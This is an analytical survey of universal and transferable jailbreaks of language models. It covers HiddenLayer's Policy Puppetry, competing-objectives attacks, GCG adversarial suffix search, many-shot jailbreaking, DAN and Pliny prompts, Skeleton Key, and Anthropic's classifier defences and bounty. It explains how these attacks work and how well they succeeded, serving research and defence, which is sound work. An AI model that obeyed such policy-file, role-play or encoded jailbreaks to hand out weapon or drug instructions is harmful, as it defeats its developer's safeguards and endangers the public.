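# Policy Puppetry and earlier research on universal jailbreaks of language models

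## What HiddenLayer claimed, and what "universal" means

Policy Puppetry is a technique for jailbreaking large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. The security company HiddenLayer published the technique on 24 April 2025, in a report by Conor McCauley, Kenneth Yeung, Jason Martin and Kasimir Schulz. They claimed that one piece of text could get nearly every major model then in use to give instructions for making weapons and drugs. Jailbreaks were already common, but most worked on only a few models and only for a while. HiddenLayer called its jailbreak "universal", meaning it works for many forbidden requests on one model, and "transferable", meaning it works unchanged on models other than the one it was made for.

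### The defences in place by 2025

A language model trained only on web text will continue almost any passage, including a recipe for explosives. Developers therefore add refusal training, which fine-tunes the model to decline harmful requests. They usually use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare the model's answers and their preferences guide further training. Because the model learns to refuse from examples, it may not refuse a harmful request that looks very different from them.

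A system prompt is the set of instructions a developer gives a model before the user writes anything. A bank might use one to limit its chatbot to questions about accounts. The model receives these instructions and the user's message as one stream of text, separated by markers, so users can try to override the developer's instructions. A prompt injection is an input that makes a model disregard the instructions of the application it runs in. HiddenLayer also uses the term for jailbreaks.

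OpenAI responded to the problem with the instruction hierarchy, which it described in an April 2024 paper. Its researchers trained a model to follow the developer's instructions over the user's when the two conflict. They offered this as a defence against both jailbreaks and prompt injections. GPT-4o mini was the first model OpenAI released with it, in July 2024.

### The method and its results

In *Novel Universal Bypass for All Major LLMs*, McCauley, Yeung and colleagues (2025) describe a method that consists mainly of wrapping a request in text that looks like a policy file, a structured file in which software keeps its settings and permissions. According to them, a model that takes the text for policy will follow it over the system prompt and its own refusal training. The text doesn't need to use a particular file format. To obtain forbidden content, they added role-play, which makes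 the request part of a fictional scene, and for some requests they also altered the spelling of sensitive words to disguise them. The result is a template with a slot for the request. They later cut the template to about 200 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) and found that it still worked on many models.

The team seems to have been surprised that the prompt worked on so many models. McCauley told Forbes (*One Prompt Can Bypass Every Major LLM's Safeguards*, 2025) that they started with a bypass that seemed very effective against ChatGPT 4o, used it to generate harmful content, and then found that the same prompt worked on practically every other model.

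McCauley and colleagues list 21 models from eight providers and mark all of them "Yes" for effectiveness, three with a qualification.

| Provider | Effective | Effective "with minor adjustments" |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5 Preview | o1, o3-mini |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview |
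| Microsoft | Copilot | |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick | |
| DeepSeek | V3, R1 | |
| Qwen | Qwen2.5 72B | |
| Mistral AI | Mixtral 8x22B | |

The three exceptions are all reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. McCauley and colleagues call them "slightly more resilient", although DeepSeek's R1, also a reasoning model, needed no adjustment. The adjustments affected only the slot for the request, but it is unclear how minor they were, because the researchers elsewhere describe the wording they used there for o1 and Gemini 2.5 as "quite a bit more complex". By HiddenLayer's count, the unmodified prompt worked on 18 of the 21 models, and the other three needed a prompt tailored to them.

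A "Yes" in this table doesn't show how reliably the attack worked, because McCauley and colleagues give no success rates or number of trials. Models answer with some randomness. If the attack works on one attempt in twenty, a tester who makes twenty attempts has a 64 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95²⁰), and could then enter the same "Yes" as for a model on which it works every time. The researchers evidently did see variation, since they recommend the altered spelling for some requests because it produces "more consistent results". The non-profit FAR.AI used a more informative measure in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), estimating what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each of four leading models reliably.

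The researchers also do not name a grader, meaning a person or program that decides by a stated rule whether an answer counts as a success. A model can stay in character and write at length but still get the chemistry wrong. HiddenLayer published screenshots of seven systems producing harmful output they should have refused, but the report contains no assessment of whether the instructions would have helped anyone.

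In one of two further demonstrations involving system prompts, the team built a healthcare chatbot whose system prompt told it to answer every request for medical advice with a fixed refusal. Policy-like text alone, with no fictional scene, got it to supply a treatment plan. This is the clearest evidence that the policy format has an effect by itself, but it concerns prompt injection. Models have no general training to refuse medical questions, so the text had to overcome only the developer's rule, and the researchers had tailored the text to that rule. The tests on weapons and drugs always combined the policy format with role-play. McCauley and colleagues did not test the role-play without the policy file, so their results cannot show how much of the jailbreak was due to the policy format, which was the new element.

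The other demonstration used a modified template to make models print their own system prompts. It worked on "many of the leading LLMs", but not on the more advanced reasoning models, and the researchers included screenshots for ChatGPT 4o and Claude 3.7. They do not explain how they checked that the models had printed their real system prompts rather than plausible inventions. Such leaks also matter more to some companies than to others. Forbes treated them as perhaps more troubling than the harmful content, because system prompts can hold proprietary logic and safety rules, but Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its Claude models and does not try to prevent their disclosure.

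### Five claims

The report bundles together several claims that could be true or false independently of one another:

1. The technique is new.
2. It is universal: it can extract "practically any form of harmful content".
3. It is transferable across vendors, architectures and training methods.
4. It is the first such technique since the instruction hierarchy.
5. It is hard to patch.

HiddenLayer claims less novelty than its headline suggests. Its researchers present the policy format as their own invention, call role-play "well-known", and describe the combination of the two as novel.

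The claim to be first is less clear. In its report's opening summary, HiddenLayer describes its technique as the first universal and transferable one after the instruction hierarchy to get past "all major frontier AI models", but in the conclusion it writes "almost all". The period is short, about a year from OpenAI's paper or nine months from GPT-4o mini. The phrase "post-instruction hierarchy" also describes the technique's date more accurately than the models it was tested on. The hierarchy was OpenAI's method, and HiddenLayer does not identify which of the 21 models had been through that kind of training. Mixtral 8x22B, for example, came out in the same month as OpenAI's paper. If a model lacked this training, a successful attack on it is not evidence that the technique defeats the instruction hierarchy.

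McCauley and colleagues attribute the weakness to the way developers train models on instructions and policy-related data, but they ran no experiment to test this. Martin told Forbes that the weakness lies deep in that data and is "not as easy to fix as a simple code flaw". Later work makes the explanation more plausible. Willison's *15 posts tagged "jailbreaking"* summarises 2026 research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who found that models judge where text comes from partly by its style. When they reworded attack texts so they no longer resembled a model's own internal writing, average attack success fell from 61 to 10 per cent. Their attacks imitated a model's reasoning rather than a policy file, so the result supports HiddenLayer's account only by analogy.

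HiddenLayer also had a commercial interest in its findings. McCauley and colleagues conclude that language models are "incapable of truly self-monitoring for dangerous content" and need additional security tools, and they name the company's own platform, with a screenshot of it detecting Policy Puppetry. The conclusion goes well beyond the evidence, which covers only the models of one month. The screenshot also narrows the claim about patching. If a separate program can recognise the template, a developer could block the attack without retraining the model, so the claim holds only for fixes that require retraining. None of this makes the results false. HiddenLayer published its prompts in full, so anyone with access to the models could check the results, and other researchers later did. The first press coverage was little help in checking them. SecurityWeek's *All Major Gen-AI Models Vulnerable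 to 'Policy Puppetry' Prompt Injection Attack* relays the company's claims and contains no independent test.

### Universal and transferable

An invented example shows the difference between the two words. Suppose someone develops three jailbreaks, P, Q and R, on model A, then tries each with three forbidden requests on three models. Each cell lists the jailbreaks that succeeded.

| Request | Model A | Model B | Model C |
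|---|---|---|---|
| Build a bomb | P, R | R | R |
| Make an illegal drug | P, Q, R | Q, R | Q, R |
| Write a computer virus | P, R | R | R |

P is universal because it unlocks every request on model A, though it fails on the other models. Q is transferable because it works on all three models, though only for the drug request. R is both. HiddenLayer claims to have found a jailbreak like R. To show this, it would need a grid like this one, with requests along one side and models along the other, but its published table lists only the models and a single result for each. The researchers give four example requests, about a biological agent, uranium, a bomb and a drug. They match a request to a named model only for Gemini 2.5 and o1, where they print the wording of the uranium request, and they don't list results for each request on any model. Their evidence is therefore stronger for transfer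 than for universality.

Researchers have also used "universal" in different senses. Zou and colleagues put the words "universal" and "transferable" in the title of their 2023 paper on adversarial suffixes, which are strings of characters that a program finds by search and an attacker adds to the end of a request. They call a suffix universal if the same string works on many different requests, and transferable if it also works on models that were not used in the search.

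McCauley and colleagues start from nearly the same definitions. In their introduction, "universal" means able to extract "any kind of harmful content from a particular model", which is a stronger condition than "many". They add that existing bypasses are not universal and almost never transferable, which is surprising because a paper with both words in its title had appeared two years earlier. Later they use "universal" in a second sense, warning of a universal bypass "across models, organizations, and architectures", which is transferability. A reader who takes the word in this looser sense will think the table of 21 models proves that the bypass is universal.

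Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a universal jailbreak as a method that "can very broadly bypass the model's safeguards" and unblock a wide range of capabilities in cybersecurity. This usage is narrower than HiddenLayer's because it concerns one company's model and one field of harm. It is also more demanding, because a jailbreak has to get past both refusal training and safeguard classifiers, which are separate models that screen inputs or outputs and block harmful ones. Anthropic's 2025 bounty was also for universal jailbreaks of a system with classifiers. HiddenLayer used the same word for a template that it had tested with a handful of requests on models whose outer defences it did not describe.

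### A definition with consequences

In June 2026 this distinction became a matter of government policy. On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of a new model: Claude Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for selected security partners. On 12 June the US government sent the company a letter ordering it to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals. A US official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationalities in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Willison, whose script queried Fable 5 every minute, lost access at 9:59 that evening, Eastern time, just over four and a half hours after the letter arrived.

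The cause was a jailbreak found by researchers at Amazon, who got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic called this a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and argued that such a finding should not be grounds for recalling a model available to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model the company tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic was defending its own product, and the government's letter gave no details that could be used to check its account. One outside reader, Katie Moussouris, the head of the firm Luta Security, supported Anthropic after reading the report at the company's request and without payment. Willison quotes her view that the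 model had done ordinary defensive work when it declined to review some code for security problems and then agreed to repair it.

The government lifted the order on 30 June, and access returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also flagged more harmless coding requests. Anthropic had also defined three grades of jailbreak. A minor one unlocks only requests that are probably harmless and that the classifiers block as a precaution. A narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a class of dangerous behaviours.

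After the model's return, Anthropic published a draft scale that rates cybersecurity jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many distinct offensive tasks it works on (breadth, "also known as universality"), how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily an attacker could get hold of it. Universality is therefore a matter of degree. The scale gives no points for transferability, although HiddenLayer had called the reach of a single prompt across models the "truly unique and groundbreaking" feature of its work. Transferability may even lower the score, since a jailbreak that gets the same answer from many weaker models adds little to what attackers already have. The scale does not cover weapons or drugs, but if the same logic were applied to Policy Puppetry, the published template would get full marks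 for availability and probably high marks for ease of use. It would still be rated 0 overall if its answers gave an attacker nothing new, and HiddenLayer did not measure whether they did.

Another problem is that developers have mostly judged reports about their own models. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave complains that they contest the severity of findings and decide alone when to update their safeguards. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, proposed a common scheme for grading jailbreaks. It follows the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the scheme grades a jailbreak by the capability it adds, its scope and how easy it is to deploy.

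## Attacks from research laboratories, 2023 to 2024

Researchers had been studying jailbreaks for almost two years when HiddenLayer published its template. Two papers from July 2023 shaped much of the later work. One explained why refusal training fails, and the other showed that automated search could find jailbreaks. In April 2024, Anthropic published an attack that depends on very long inputs.

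### Why refusal training fails

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, traced the failures of refusal training to two causes, one of which they named "competing objectives". Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes these goals conflict. For example, the attacker might tell the model to open its answer with enthusiastic agreement. The model follows this instruction because it looks harmless, and a refusal would then be a very unlikely continuation.

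They called the other cause "mismatched generalization". Refusal training covers only a small part of the range of text a model learns from. Their main example was Base64, a standard encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. GPT-4 could read requests encoded this way, but its refusal training probably contained none.

The team tried about 30 attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, using 32 requests drawn from the developers' own safety testing, and labelled every answer by hand. To test their explanation, they also altered some attacks to remove the supposed cause. Telling GPT-4 to begin its answer with an agreeable phrase worked on 22 per cent of the requests, while telling it to begin with a plain greeting worked on 6 per cent. An attack that banned the usual wording of refusals worked on 25 per cent, but on none when the team reversed its rules. These differences rest on few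 requests (22 against 6 per cent is seven requests against two), but they are in the direction the explanation predicts.

GPT-4 answered 34 per cent of the requests encoded in Base64, and Claude answered 38 per cent. The method hardly ever worked on the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly could not decode the text. Wei and his co-authors concluded that making models larger would not solve the problem, because refusal training has to cover each new ability.

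The strongest attacks exploited both causes. On a second set of 317 requests, which the researchers had not looked at while designing the attacks, one combination worked on 93 per cent with GPT-4 and 87 per cent with Claude. Claude resisted every role-play attack, including one that worked on 75 per cent of the 32 requests with GPT-4, and there is some evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role-play. Respelling words with look-alike characters also failed on Claude, so neither of the two familiar techniques in Policy Puppetry, role-play and altered spelling, worked by itself against that model in 2023.

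Wei and colleagues could not inspect the weights or training data of either model, so their evidence for the two causes is indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls this explanation "a prominent hypothesis" and describes the reasons for the failures as insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) revisits mismatched generalization with attacks that combine techniques a model can resist individually.

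### Suffixes found by search

The attacks in *Jailbroken* took human ingenuity. Later the same month, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) described a program that finds jailbreaks automatically. The method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), searches for short, mostly nonsensical adversarial suffixes.

The search does not aim at any particular harmful text. It aims to make the model begin its answer with a sentence that agrees to the request and restates it, because a model that has started to comply usually continues. The program minimises this quantity, called the loss:

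L(s) = −log p(y | x, s)

Here x is the request, s is the suffix, y is the agreeing sentence, and p is the probability that the model starts its answer with y. The loss falls from 6.9 when p is 0.001 to 0.69 when p is 0.5.

A suffix of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000 allow 640,000 single-token replacements, and testing them all would take too long. The program therefore computes the gradient, which estimates how much each replacement would lower the loss. It shortlists the 256 most promising tokens for each position, tests 512 replacements picked at random from the shortlists, and keeps the best one. It repeats this process for 500 rounds. Computing the gradient requires the model's weights, the numbers set during training. An attacker can therefore run GCG on an open model, whose weights anyone can download, but not on GPT-4.

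To make a suffix universal, Zou and colleagues added up the losses for 25 harmful requests, adding each new request only after the suffix worked on the earlier ones. They then tested the suffixes on 100 requests not used in the search. A suffix made on Vicuna-7B, an open model, worked on 98 per cent of them, and one made on Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat worked on 84 per cent. This is much better evidence of universality than HiddenLayer's four example requests.

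To make suffixes that would transfer to other models, the researchers also optimized them against the summed losses of several models. They optimized two suffixes on two sizes of Vicuna, and a third on those models plus two sizes of Guanaco, another open model. They then tested the suffixes on commercial models with 388 new requests. The table gives the percentage of requests each model answered.

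| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Any of four suffixes | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

The bottom row counts a request as answered if any of the three suffixes, or a fourth that combined them, worked. It measures the success of an attacker who can keep trying, and gives little information about how well one fixed string transfers. For Google's PaLM 2, the researchers also collected eight answers per attempt and counted a success if any of them was harmful. The paper's overview gives a different figure for GPT-4, 53.6 per cent.

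Claude 2 resisted the attack almost completely, perhaps partly because of a filter on its inputs. The researchers also suspected that the suffixes worked so often on GPT-3.5 because they were made for Vicuna, which had been trained on ChatGPT's answers and was in effect a rough copy of GPT-3.5.

### The later record of the suffixes

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, found that the suffixes transfer much less well than reported in 2023. They repeated the search with the same combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco, allowing up to 24 hours for each suffix, and tested the resulting suffixes on 13 open models. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. On three of the open models, all trained with RLHF or similar methods, the suffixes had no effect on average. Even suffixes made for the smaller Llama 2 chat model failed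 on the larger one.

In the paper's title, "universal" means transferable between models. Many of the suffixes also did well in the stricter sense of working across different requests. On models that had learned to refuse only by imitating example answers, most suffixes worked on requests that were not used in the search, including requests on different subjects.

Wang, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Stand on The Shoulders of Giants*, compared their own attack, JailExpert, with GCG. GCG suffixes made on Llama-2-7B worked on 35 per cent of 110 requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 25 per cent with Gemini 1.5 Pro, 6 per cent with GPT-4 Turbo and 3 per cent with GPT-4. Several things could explain the drop on GPT-4 from about 30 per cent to 3. Wang and colleagues started from a different open model, and they counted only answers that a grading model gave the highest score for harm. OpenAI had also had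 time to react, since Zou's team had shared its results with the company before publication.

In the most recent test of prompt injection, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr hid GCG strings in the emails and files that an AI agent reads while it works (*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, 2026). The strings took control of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in 24.1 per cent of cases, but strings made on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5. Another method, in which a language model keeps rewriting an attack in ordinary English, reached 45.2 per cent on Qwen3-4B and did not need access to the model's weights. The programs that search for attack strings have also improved. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents made new search algorithms, mostly by recombining parts of existing ones, and these beat more than 30 earlier algorithms.

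### Why jailbreaks transfer at all

It is odd that the suffixes transfer, since the search fits each one to the weights of particular models. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause inside the models. They used a "refusal direction" found in earlier work, which is the difference between a model's average internal state on harmful requests and its average state on harmless ones. Adding this difference to the internal state makes a model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model answer harmful ones.

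The team made 10,000 suffixes for each of four open models and measured how far each suffix moved the model's internal state against the refusal direction. The suffixes that moved it furthest were the most likely to transfer. Requests that only weakly activated the refusal direction to begin with were easier to jailbreak. Similarity in meaning between requests had little effect on transfer.

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, found that suffixes worked on more requests when they more strongly dominated the information reaching the last few tokens before the answer. Suppressing this effect at least halved the attack's success while reducing the model's usefulness only slightly.

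Both of these studies concern suffixes. Angell, Brinkmann and He's *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (2025) is more relevant to Policy Puppetry because they tested 33 kinds of jailbreak, including hand-written ones. They applied each to 313 harmful requests on 20 open models and collected ten answers every time. They also measured how similar two models were by checking whether they agreed on which harmless prompts were similar. A jailbreak was more likely to transfer if it worked strongly on the first model and if the two models were similar. No pair of very similar models showed weak transfer, though some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer.

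They then deliberately made models more similar by training one to imitate another's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. Jailbreaks that worked on the imitator became more effective against the original, even though the imitator had never trained on the original's answers to harmful requests. This supports what Zou's team had suspected about Vicuna and GPT-3.5.

Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks result from a deeper flaw in how models represent text, not merely from a failure of refusal training to generalise. Their experiments don't quite establish this, because the two explanations could both be true. Mismatched generalisation would explain why a jailbreak works on one model, and similarity between models would explain why it then works on another. The result does offer a different explanation of why HiddenLayer's template transferred across 21 models. The models may represent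 text in similar ways, whether or not they had all learned from policy-related data.

### Many-shot jailbreaking

A model's context window is the amount of text it can process at once. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) reports that the typical window held about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, at the start of 2023, and that some models could take a million or more by April 2024. The company's researchers used the extra room to fill the input with an invented conversation in which an assistant answers one harmful question after another, and put the real request at the end. Anil, Durmus and colleagues report in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* that the attack had no effect on Claude 2.0 with five such exchanges but worked consistently with 256.

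The attack appears to exploit in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input. Anil's team found that success follows a power law:

−E[log P] = C·n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of examples, P is the probability of a harmful answer, and E is an average over many requests. C reflects how unlikely that answer is when there are few examples, α is how quickly more examples raise that probability, and K is a limit that remains however many examples are added. With invented values of 8 for C, 0.5 for α and 0 for K, the typical probability of a harmful answer is 0.03 per cent with one example, 13.5 per cent with 16 and 61 per cent with 256.

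Performance on harmless tasks, such as answering trivia questions, follows the same kind of curve. If the same mechanism is responsible, a developer may find it hard to remove the weakness without making models worse at learning from examples. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models needed fewer examples.

The researchers also tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, and found that about 128 examples were enough to change every model's behaviour. This comparison used yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy, while the requests about weapons and disinformation were tested on Claude 2.0. The examples did not have to match the topic of the final request as long as they were varied. For requests about deception, a mixture of examples from other categories worked, but examples about discrimination alone did not. Anil and colleagues therefore thought that a long and varied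 enough set of examples might serve as a universal jailbreak, though they did not build one.

Retraining had little success. Both ordinary refusal training and training aimed at this attack raised C but left α almost unchanged. In the invented case above, doubling C to 16 would raise the number of examples an attacker needs for the same result from 64 to 256. That may be enough protection for a model with a short context window, but it only delays an attacker who has a long one.

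Changing the input worked better. Against an attack with 205 examples, inserting examples of refusals cut the success rate from 61 to 54 per cent, and placing warnings before and after the user's text cut it to 2 per cent. The team did not measure how much the warnings interfere with ordinary use. Anthropic reported that it had adopted some mitigations and had told other developers about the attack in advance. Its 2025 safeguard classifiers also work outside the model's refusal training. Angell's team recommends such classifiers too, because an attacker can use an imitation of a model to find ways around the safeguards in the original's weights.

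### The three attacks compared

| | Wei and colleagues | Zou and colleagues | Anil and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Ordinary chat | Weights of an open model, then ordinary chat | Programming interface that accepts an invented conversation |
| Effort | Some writing by hand | Up to a day of computing per suffix | Hundreds of examples, which another model can write |
| Universality | 93% of 317 requests on GPT-4 | 98% of 100 requests on Vicuna, 84% on Llama 2 | Plausible with varied examples |
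| Transfer | 87% on Claude v1.3 with the same combination | About 30% on GPT-4 in 2023, 3% in a 2025 test | Five models, on personality questions |
| Grading | By hand | Any reasonable attempt to comply | A program that detects refusals, plus probabilities |

The attack that took the most work has the weakest record of working on other models. The best combination from *Jailbroken*, which needed neither model weights nor computing, comes closest to what HiddenLayer later claimed. That single method worked on most requests with the leading models of two companies, but it failed on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was not capable enough to follow it.

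Unlike HiddenLayer, all three teams published success rates. None of them systematically checked whether the harmful answers were correct, although Wei's team had the impression that they often were. Such checks matter particularly for measuring transfer, because Angell's team found that weak graders often count an answer as a success when it contains neither a refusal nor anything harmful, which makes jailbreaks appear to transfer better than they do.

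## Hand-written jailbreaks and Anthropic's bounty

Ordinary users were writing jailbreaks within weeks of ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, well before the laboratories published theirs. They shared them on Reddit, Discord and websites that collect prompts. The best known was "Do Anything Now" (DAN), which asks ChatGPT to play a character with no rules. Some people wrote jailbreaks for the challenge. Fortune (2023) profiled one of them, Alex Albert, a 22-year-old computer science student who treated refusals as a puzzle.

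### The first shared prompts

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, sorted 78 prompts from one such website into three types. Pretending places the request in an invented situation, such as a role-play. Attention shifting gives the model a different task, such as translating or continuing a text, and the model produces the forbidden answer while doing it. Privilege escalation claims a special mode or status in which the rules do not apply. All but two of the prompts used pretending. About 18 per cent used privilege escalation and 6 per cent attention shifting, mostly in combination with pretending. Policy Puppetry would also be a combination, since its fictional scene is pretending and its imitation policy file is close to privilege escalation.

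The team tried every prompt five times with 40 questions on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and judged the answers by hand. Ten of the questions were about political campaigning and government decisions, which GPT-4 answered every time even without a jailbreak. On the other 30, the published counts work out at a success rate of 83 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 66 per cent for GPT-4. (Liu and colleagues give 87.2 per cent for GPT-4, but their counts yield that figure for GPT-3.5 Turbo, with the ten unrestricted questions included.)

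They also compared versions of DAN from February and March 2023. Version 5.0 succeeded in 93 of 200 attempts, version 7.0 in 196 and version 9.0 in all 200. Their explanation is that OpenAI had started to block the older wording and the prompt's writers had adapted.

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, followed this activity for a year. They collected 15,140 prompts from 14 sources, of which users had labelled 1,405 as jailbreaks. The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, 79 per cent of which posted only one. But 28 accounts kept revising jailbreaks for over 100 days, and one shared 36 of them in 250 days. Some Discord users asked others not to pass prompts on, so that developers would not notice them.

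The researchers grouped prompts with similar wording, took 55 from the 11 largest groups, and tested them on six models with 390 questions. On GPT-3.5, the average prompt succeeded 69 per cent of the time and the best one nearly always. But the questions alone succeeded 41 per cent of the time, because they included subjects such as legal and financial advice. Five prompts exceeded 95 per cent on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for more than 240 days. On each of the other four models, all from other developers, the best prompt succeeded between 91 and 97 per cent of the time. The best prompt may have differed between models, so the results show that prompts written for ChatGPT often worked on other models, but not that any single prompt worked on all of them.

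OpenAI responded with an update on 6 November 2023, after which 71 per cent of the prompts succeeded less than a tenth of the time. But the new protection depended heavily on exact wording. When the researchers changed a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts, the success rate rose from 48 to 86 per cent. They also tried three external filters, the best of which lowered the success rate by only 9 percentage points.

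### Pliny and Skeleton Key

The most prominent writer of jailbreaks uses the pseudonym Pliny the Liberator. According to VentureBeat, Pliny has been jailbreaking leading models, including Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Phi, since 2023. The jailbreaks tend to appear soon after a model's release. In the Latent Space podcast interview *Jailbreaking AGI* (2025), a host recalled that GPT-5.1 had lasted about a day before it was jailbroken.

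Pliny keeps many of the prompts in an open collection on the code-sharing site GitHub, where 12,818 users had starred it by September 2025. SourcePulse's *L1B3RT4S* describes them as a mix of role-play, creative phrasing and unusual formatting. In the interview, Pliny claimed to specialise in universal jailbreaks and attributed the work to "99% intuition", built up over many hours with the models.

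Pliny's reasons for publishing include freedom of information and speech. Pliny also said that people need to find out quickly what models can do, and that shared prompts speed this up. Finally, Pliny argued that refusals make models less capable and creative while doing little for safety, because an experienced attacker will simply switch to another model. This last argument fails if the strongest model can help with a weapon and the unprotected ones cannot, because switching then gains the attacker nothing. Publication helps defenders as well as attackers. Pliny's collaborator John V told Latent Space that several AI security start-ups build their products with material copied from the pair's Discord server, which has about 40,000 members.

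Pliny's posts are demonstrations rather than measurements, but *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by Anthropic employees, offers some confirmation. It names one of Pliny's templates, alongside DAN, as an example of a universal jailbreak and says the template succeeds on models without safeguard classifiers.

Microsoft announced a hand-written jailbreak called Skeleton Key in June 2024. It gets a model to change its rules so that the model attaches a warning to a harmful answer instead of refusing. Microsoft reported that it worked on seven models from six companies, and on subjects ranging from explosives to self-harm. Ten months later, HiddenLayer made the same kind of claim about Policy Puppetry, which it tested on three times as many models.

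### Written rules as training data

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a much stronger version of the external filters that had little effect in 2023. They start from a "constitution", a plain-English list of what content to allow and what to block. In the example from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the list allows recipes for mustard but not mustard gas.

A model without refusal training uses the list to write many requests and answers, some harmful and some harmless. Anthropic then creates variations by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and uses a model to generate more attacks. It trains the classifiers on all of this and on ordinary harmless text. If a new danger appears, the company can amend the list and generate new data.

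One classifier reads the user's input. Another reads the answer while the model is writing it, and after each token estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. In training, the estimate is

p_t = (1 − ω)·s_t + ω·max(s_1, …, s_t)

Here s_t is the classifier's score after token t, and ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. At the start, each token's score counts separately, which keeps training stable. Later, only the highest score so far counts. This matches how the classifier is used, where one score above the threshold permanently stops the answer. With scores of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.3, p_3 is 0.3 at the start of training and 0.7 at the end.

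### The private bounty

Anthropic tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 per jailbreak, depending on how many of ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons the jailbreak got the model to answer. It invited 405 of 800 applicants through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes, and 183 people actively took part over two months. The researchers' best estimate of the total effort is 4,720 hours, and the "over 3,000 hours" in their headline result is the low end of their range.

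To grade the answers, Sharma and colleagues asked a model without safeguards the same questions and turned its answers into checklists of technical details. A second model counted how many of those details a participant had obtained. An answer passed if it scored at least half the unguarded model's average, and a universal jailbreak had to pass on all ten questions. HiddenLayer's report has no comparable grading method. Even so, because the checklists came from a model, they measure how closely an answer resembles what an unguarded model would write, which doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct.

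None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, and nine passed on more than six. When the researchers required answers as detailed as the unguarded model's, no report passed on more than five questions, and no participant passed on more than six across all their reports. One report initially looked like a complete success because a fault in the system had let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged the answer.

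Anthropic concentrated on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice cannot tell which answers are wrong. If an attacker has an independent 60 per cent chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. Sharma and colleagues use this kind of model, with the same 60 per cent, as an illustration. In practice the steps are neither independent nor equally hard, and someone with some training might need help with only one.

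The bigger problem was that the prototype refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it impossible to sell. The most successful participants also mostly worked around the grading, by rewording questions until they looked harmless or by asking for very long answers that would cover more items on the checklist.

The classifiers provided almost all of the protection when the researchers later replayed a tenth of the participants' prompts on several set-ups. Even on a model with no refusal training, only 16 per cent succeeded, probably because of all the rewording. Refusal training lowered this to 14 per cent, an input classifier to 2 per cent, and both classifiers together to 0.5 per cent.

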